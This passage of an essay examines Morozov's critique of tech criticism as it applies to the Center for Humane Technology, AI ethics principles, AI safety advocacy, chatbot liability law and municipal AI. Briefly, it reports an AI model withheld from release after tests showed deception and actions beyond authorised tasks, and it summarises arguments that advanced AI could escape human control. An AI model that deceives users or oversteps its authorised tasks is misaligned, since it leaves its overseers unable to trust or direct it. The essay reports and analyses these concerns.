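A randomised experiment suggests what tools of this general kind can do. For "Digital Addiction" (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 Americans with Android phones and installed an app that recorded their use. They let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits on their own apps. Over twelve weeks, this group spent 22 minutes a day less on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, a fall of 16 per cent, without being paid to set limits. The economists separately offered some participants the equivalent of $2.50 for each hour they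 cut, and these people reduced their use by 39 per cent while the offer lasted.

Twenty-two minutes a day is a worthwhile gain, and about ten times the two-minute reduction Facebook made in the use of its own service. The comparison is rough, because the experiment covered several apps and its participants had volunteered for a study of phone use. Still, the difference suggests that design matters a good deal more than Morozov's joke about lattes implies. It also fits his economic explanation, since the economists who supplied the limits, unlike Facebook, had no advertising revenue to lose.

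### Would public ownership be enough?

Sacasas accepted Tarnoff and Weigel's economic criticism but not their alternative, which was to democratise technology instead of humanising it. They suggested a worker-owned Uber, a user-owned Facebook and a socially owned "smart city" like the one Barcelona was developing. Sacasas replied in The Frailest Thing that the new owners would still need some shared idea of what is good for people. Most of them might be content to trade their data for convenience, and others might not want to live in a smart city, whoever owned it.

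Tarnoff and Weigel had tried to do without such an idea, arguing that human nature changes along with human tools and therefore cannot serve as a stable standard. They cited research suggesting that the hand evolved to manipulate stone tools. Sacasas answered that this took many millennia and tells us very little about how to judge a technology today. He added that Lewis Mumford, whom Morozov had named among the last popular radicals, based his attack on authoritarian technology on an account of human nature.

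Sacasas is right about this, as Jacobs was about flourishing. A platform's new owners would still have to choose what it does. But ownership also matters on Sacasas's own terms, because users who owned Facebook could vote to remove a feature they thought was bad for them, whereas now they can only ask the company to remove it.

His objection also counts against the Center. In The New Atlantis he pointed out that the Center wrote about "our humanity" and "how we want to live" as if people already agreed on these things. Voting is one way to make decisions when people disagree, and neither the Center's design standards nor its work with employees gave the public a vote.

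### "Human downgrading"

In April 2019 the Center presented a new agenda to more than three hundred people at a San Francisco concert hall. According to a magazine report quoted by the blog pbokelly (2019), the audience included co-founders of Pinterest, Craigslist and Apple, vice-presidents of Google and Facebook, and several prominent venture capitalists. Harris introduced the term "human downgrading" for harms including shorter attention spans, isolation, polarisation and the loss of a shared sense of truth. He traced them all to the competition for attention.

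Harris's audience of executives fits Morozov's argument very well. Even supporters expressed doubts on the Center's own forum, in *Critical Discussion of Tristan Harris' Event*. One wrote that the solution on offer was "one of self-regulation". Another asked whether Harris expected chief executives to abandon their shareholders and switch to subscriptions, which is the dilemma Morozov poses. A third defended Harris as a diplomat who could not tell a room full of executives that he meant to break up their companies, and said the Center would apply political pressure elsewhere.

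A fourth complained that the Center gave ordinary people no way to act, and that Harris had posted on the forum perhaps once. By then the forum's members had formed a separate organisation, the Humane Tech Community. So the Center still lacked the kind of popular movement Morozov had hoped for in 2014.

The supporter who expected political pressure was right. Two months later Harris asked the Senate Commerce Committee to apply fiduciary law to the platforms, which would require them to act in their users' interests, as a lawyer must for a client. He compared Facebook and Google to a priest who hears two billion people's confessions and sells access to the confession booth. He said the advertising model forces companies to use what they know in harmful ways, and that only pressure from policymakers, shareholders and the media had ever changed their behaviour.

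By this point the argument about persuasion no longer fits Harris. He was asking lawmakers to change what companies could profitably do, a way out of the dilemma that Carr had not taken in *The Glass Cage*. He still wanted private companies to compete, but under rules that would reward humane products. In January 2020 he advised a House subcommittee to give the job to existing agencies instead of creating a new one (Nextgov, *Experts Recommend Expanding Agencies’ Authorities to Combat Online Deception*, 2020).

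### *The Social Dilemma*

The Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, which features Harris prominently, came out in September 2020, and 38 million households watched it in its first 28 days. The film was less political than his testimony. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him that December in *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (2020), said it left out solutions almost entirely.

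Harris acknowledged that people had criticised the Center for not offering concrete solutions. He answered that only the companies can run the experiments that would show what works, and that they would rather not know, because they would then be responsible for the harms. This answer is reasonable for the details of a news feed, but it is a poor excuse for not proposing laws. Harris did go on to suggest that Congress could ban large platforms from using finely targeted behavioural advertising and make them charge subscriptions, with a subsidised basic version for people who could not pay. He called this "a very aggressive act" and said it would need a public movement.

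Harris also dismissed the changes that companies had made voluntarily, calling Instagram's decision to hide the number of likes "cosmetic". He compared relying on browser extensions that block distractions to building a nuclear power plant in a town and telling the residents to buy their own hazmat suits. But the Center did publish advice for individuals, such as turning off most notifications, and Harris recommended it to Wiblin's listeners.

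The subscription proposal addresses much of Tarnoff and Weigel's 2018 criticism. Facebook earned nearly all its revenue from advertising, so such a law would hurt it far more than losing two minutes of each user's day. But the law would not change ownership, and Morozov wanted to take personal data out of the market altogether. He would probably still have called Harris a faux-radical, although Harris had by then stopped relying on companies to reform themselves.

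Morozov's complaint about depoliticised criticism applies better to the way Harris explained political conflict. Harris told Wiblin that he had been talking to couples' therapists about how to heal the nation. When Wiblin pointed out that Australians had the same internet but had not become nearly as divided as Americans, Harris replied that platforms amplify whatever division a country starts with. That may be true, but it means the original division had other causes. Ganesh had suggested in 2018 that fixing Facebook would not deal with poverty, xenophobia, weakened public institutions or the effects of the 2008 financial crisis.

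## What does the argument imply for AI ethics and AI safety advocacy?

Morozov discusses neither AI ethics nor AI safety advocacy in "The Taming of Tech Criticism". He mentions self-driving cars and face recognition only as examples of automation. AI ethics is work on harms such as bias, surveillance and exploitation, and on principles and rules to prevent them. AI safety advocacy is public campaigning to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Three scholars made a charge like Morozov's against AI ethics in 2019, and Morozov wrote about AI safety in 2023.

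The argument applies well to the ethical principles that companies publish. It applies less well to campaigners who sue those companies or want to stop them. It is of little use on the risk of losing control of AI, because a public owner could lose control too.

### Principles for AI

In "Better, Nicer, Clearer, Cooler" (2019), Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark examined prominent statements of values for ethical AI. They found that the statements mostly treated ethics as a matter of good design under expert guidance and seldom addressed whether a given system should be built at all. Morozov raises a similar question about the smart energy meter. A company's promise that its face-recognition software will work equally well on every skin colour may be worth having, but a city still has to decide whether it wants cameras that recognise people.

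Morozov later took the criticism further in The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, where he imagines a democratic board that requires AI systems to meet agreed measures of fairness, privacy, energy use and well-being. He thinks the result would still feel as if it "was designed over our heads". As evidence, he cites the mockery of image generators whose makers had tried to hard-code diversity. He says people laughed because diversity appeared as a fixed setting instead of growing out of a change in social practice. He is guessing at their reasons, and some may have disliked the aim itself. But if he is right, giving the public control over the principles would not be enough either.

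The charge of avoiding politics applies less to some recent work. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, argues that the US government became "chief enabler" of American AI firms under both Biden and Trump, through investment, executive power and a failure to regulate. The institute treats the firms as economic actors, as Morozov wanted critics to do.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a statement of principles like those of 2019, but with different backers. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Christian organisations, the Center for Humane Technology and safety groups such as Pause AI also endorsed it. The *Pro Human Declaration* petition page has "Avoiding Concentration of Power" as one of its five headings, and the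 campaigners write that AI "belongs to all of us – not just a few billionaires."

That language is close to Tarnoff and Weigel's, but none of the five headings calls for public ownership. The declaration shows that a statement of AI principles can address power. Because it comes from campaigners, it isn't evidence that companies' own statements have begun to do so.

### "AGI-ism"

Morozov (2023) addressed AI safety directly in *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*. A month earlier, more than 350 executives, researchers and academics had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Morozov replied that the real risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, "are political and won't be fixed by taming rebellious robots." He used "A.G.I.-ism" to mean the belief that AGI is inevitable and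 that a safe version would benefit everyone.

Morozov argues that this belief repeats three biases of neoliberalism: that private firms do better than public ones, that adapting to reality is better than transforming it, and that efficiency matters more than social concerns. Uber is his example of the first. It offered cities cheap rides at its investors' expense, then raised its prices and stranded people who had come to rely on it instead of buses and trains. He expects AI companies to do the same to public services. His example of the second is a scheme that rewarded Chicago metro passengers for avoiding rush hour, even though the city could have spent more on the metro instead. He would rather see a "Manhattan Project" for culture and education than one for AI safety.

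On this argument, safe AGI takes the place of the humane energy meter, because safety advocates ask how to build it well and skip the question of whether to build it. This is a fair criticism of someone like Sam Altman of OpenAI, who presents AGI as both dangerous and necessary. It doesn't fit people who want nobody to build AGI. Morozov mentions the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month moratorium on advanced systems, but writes as though everyone worried about AGI saw no alternative to AGI. Six months is short, and some signatories may have thought AGI inevitable. But groups such as Pause AI ask the question that Morozov said humanist critics could not answer, without the radical programme he thought necessary.

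### The Center in court and Congress

The Center for Humane Technology works on both AI ethics and AI safety. In March 2023 Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin gave a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma". They argued that a technology that confers power starts a race, and that the race ends in tragedy unless the competitors coordinate. Harris had explained the attention economy in much the same way. In TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026), he attributes the AI race to companies, countries and egos, and only the egos resemble the explanations Morozov objected to. Harris now also talks about labour, which Morozov accused critics of avoiding. *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026) reports his warning about what unchecked AI could do to employment.

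The Center for Humane Technology has changed its methods more than its explanations. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that runs chatbots with invented personalities, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had been having sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. The Center gave her lawyers expert advice. According to Fortune (2026), the legal claims in this and similar cases included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability. When the judge denied a motion to dismiss in May 2025, the Center called the ruling a "legal milestone".

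The case never reached trial. In January 2026, Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI, its two founders and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. Fortune reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case. The parties had 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

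Because the case settled, it produced no final judgment on whether a chatbot is a product whose maker is liable for its defects. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) described courts as still unsure. The institute, which campaigns on AI safety, offered state legislatures a model law to resolve the question.

A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, has a similar purpose. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Hawley, a Republican, had earlier backed part of Carr's plan for social media. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue in federal court, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The bill would not require developers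 to take particular steps. The Center for Humane Technology praised it in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, and says in *Policy in Action* that it was one of the earliest groups to call for liability.

The Center for Humane Technology makes similar but broader demands in *The AI Roadmap*. It opposes the legal defences that a chatbot's output is protected speech and that an AI product deserves legal personhood. It also wants developers to prove that their products are safe before releasing them, and compares this to safety trials for drugs.

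All of this is political. The Center for Humane Technology now starts with a design choice, such as making a chatbot seem human, and raises it with judges and legislators.

The AI LEAD Act would still leave the market in place. A company could redesign a harmful chatbot, withdraw it, or keep selling it and pay damages. The law would make harm more expensive, but it would let the company decide whether to offer teenagers artificial companions at all, a decision Morozov would want the public to make.

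Morozov's essay on AGI also suggests an objection to how Garcia's case ended, although he was not writing about it. He attacked the economic doctrine that a polluting factory and its victims should bargain over compensation in private instead of going to court. Garcia did go to court, but the parties then settled on terms the public cannot see. A grieving family has good reason to accept a settlement, but it binds only the people who sign it. A statute would bind every company, which is a good reason for the Center to lobby as well as litigate.

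Raskin seems to recognise that lobbying needs public support. In a conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology, he said that only a "human movement" could outweigh trillions of dollars of investment in AI. But the Center explains little about how movements win. In *What's at Stake*, it says that the Industrial Revolution "led to the enshrining of workers' rights", whereas Morozov credited trade unions and left-wing parties with winning such rights. The Center began by convening experts in law, technology and philosophy, who contributed to its report *Preserving What Makes Us Human*. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark had criticised AI ethics for relying on experts in this way. However, the unions behind the declaration give the campaign a broader base than the Center had in 2019.

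### What companies do when they know better

Morozov doubted that companies would change much even if they knew better. AI company leaders showed that they did know in September 2026, when the heads of several major developers called for a "pause" on AI development, according to *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), by the digital-rights group Fight for the Future. Evan Greer, the group's director, replied that people should believe the warnings but not trust the industry to regulate itself, and she asked for strict regulation.

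In February, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November, shortly before the company went public, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (2026), the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped commitments. The Center counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November in its newsletter "AISN #86" (2026).

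Anthropic's case supports Morozov's argument. The company was already warning about the dangers of AI, so it did not need critics to point them out. But a company that pauses development alone risks losing customers and investors to its rivals, however well it understands the dangers.

OpenAI provides a counterexample. Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026) that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

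So safety standards can change what a company releases, and somebody had to argue for those standards, which makes Morozov's word "pointless" too strong. But it is unclear how much persuasion mattered, because customers would not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and selling it could have been bad for business. The sacrifice was also limited. OpenAI delayed a product but kept competing, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

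Two companies are too few to settle the matter, but they fit a weaker version of Morozov's claim, that a company may listen to criticism of a particular model but will rarely agree to fall behind its competitors. If that is right, advocates who want a pause would do better to ask governments to impose it on every developer at once.

### Many projects instead of a few companies

Morozov's own remedy goes beyond regulation. In *The AI We Deserve*, Morozov (2024) describes a language-learning app he made in an afternoon, although he cannot program, by having ChatGPT write the code. He was impressed but disliked the terms. One of the services cost $99 a month, and OpenAI had no reason to help thousands of people share answers when it could charge each of them separately. He wanted public and "solidarity-based" alternatives, and he insisted, much as he had in 2015, that they would need "a radical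 political project".

Brian Merchant, a journalist who replied in the same forum, asked how to get there. His best example was the 2023 Hollywood screenwriters' strike, which won writers the right to decide how to use AI in their work for the three years of their contract. In 2015 Morozov had written that political battles over working time were "long gone". The strike was about control of a tool rather than hours, but it shows that a strong union can still win a fight over technology.

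In *Socialism After AI*, Morozov calls for "municipal, cooperative, and movement-based AI projects" alongside the corporate giants. A city might run open models trained on public documents and local knowledge, and use them in schools, clinics and housing offices under rules set by residents. Artists and archivists might build models for endangered languages. People would try living with these arrangements, and could change or abandon them. He prefers experiment to planning because he thinks people discover what they value in AI partly by using it.

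Morozov was criticizing Aaron Benanav, a scholar of work and automation who proposes that elected boards should decide which investments an economy makes. Benanav replied in *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in The Ideas Letter, that Morozov never says who would allocate scarce resources among these projects, or how. A school can try out existing AI tools freely. But if a custom system for a whole district cost 20 to 30 million of the 100 million points in the education sector's annual investment budget (points are the unit of account in Benanav's scheme), it would displace other things that schools need. AI also competes for computing power and electricity with the move to green energy, which Benanav would put first.

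In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov objects that he did ask for institutions that would support experiments "at scale, with real resources". But this doesn't explain how those institutions would choose between a school's project and a clinic's. He largely concedes the point: "The man wants blueprints; I've handed him a mood board." He says designing such mechanisms is mostly "a fool's errand", because capitalism wins support by promising people new powers, which a socialism of committees and meetings does not. He also says Benanav cannot explain why anyone would fight for the boards Benanav proposes.

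Benanav is more convincing than Morozov about resources, but Morozov makes a fair point about motivation. That point also counts against his own proposal, since he names no party, union or movement that is fighting for municipal AI.

In 2015 Morozov complained that radical critics had no idea how to use sensors, algorithms and databanks for anything but a neoliberal agenda. He now has several ideas for other uses, but the political project that would carry them out is still missing. In one respect he is less definite than he was in 2015, when he gave New Left Review a plan for personal data that specified who would own the data and who would pay to use them.

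### Could a public owner lose control?

Safety advocates can also reply that changing the owner would not make a dangerous AI safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they say that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Developers train a model until it performs well rather than coding its goals directly, so it may learn to pursue something they did not intend. A city council or a workers' cooperative that used the same methods would face the same problem.

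One can accept the point about ownership while doubting that the outcome would be so deadly. The model that OpenAI shelved is a small example. The company had planned to release it but didn't because of how it behaved in tests, so OpenAI had not chosen this fault for the sake of profit. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl plant, so public ownership does not guarantee caution with other technologies either.

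Ownership could still affect how much risk the owner takes. A company under pressure from investors may release a model before testing it properly, while a public body without competitors could wait. But governments also compete, so a nationalised laboratory might race just as hard against a foreign one. Harris includes countries among the causes of the race, and the AI Now Institute describes American administrations pushing their own firms to stay ahead.

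Morozov has not answered this objection. In 2023 he wrote only that AGI "may or may not prove an existential threat", depending on how and whether "the robot rebellion" unfolds. Most of the projects he favours would probably not raise the problem in its severe form, because a model that helps a housing office with local documents does not need to be smarter than people. If cities and cooperatives tried to match the largest companies' systems, they would need the same technical safeguards, which a vote among residents would not provide.
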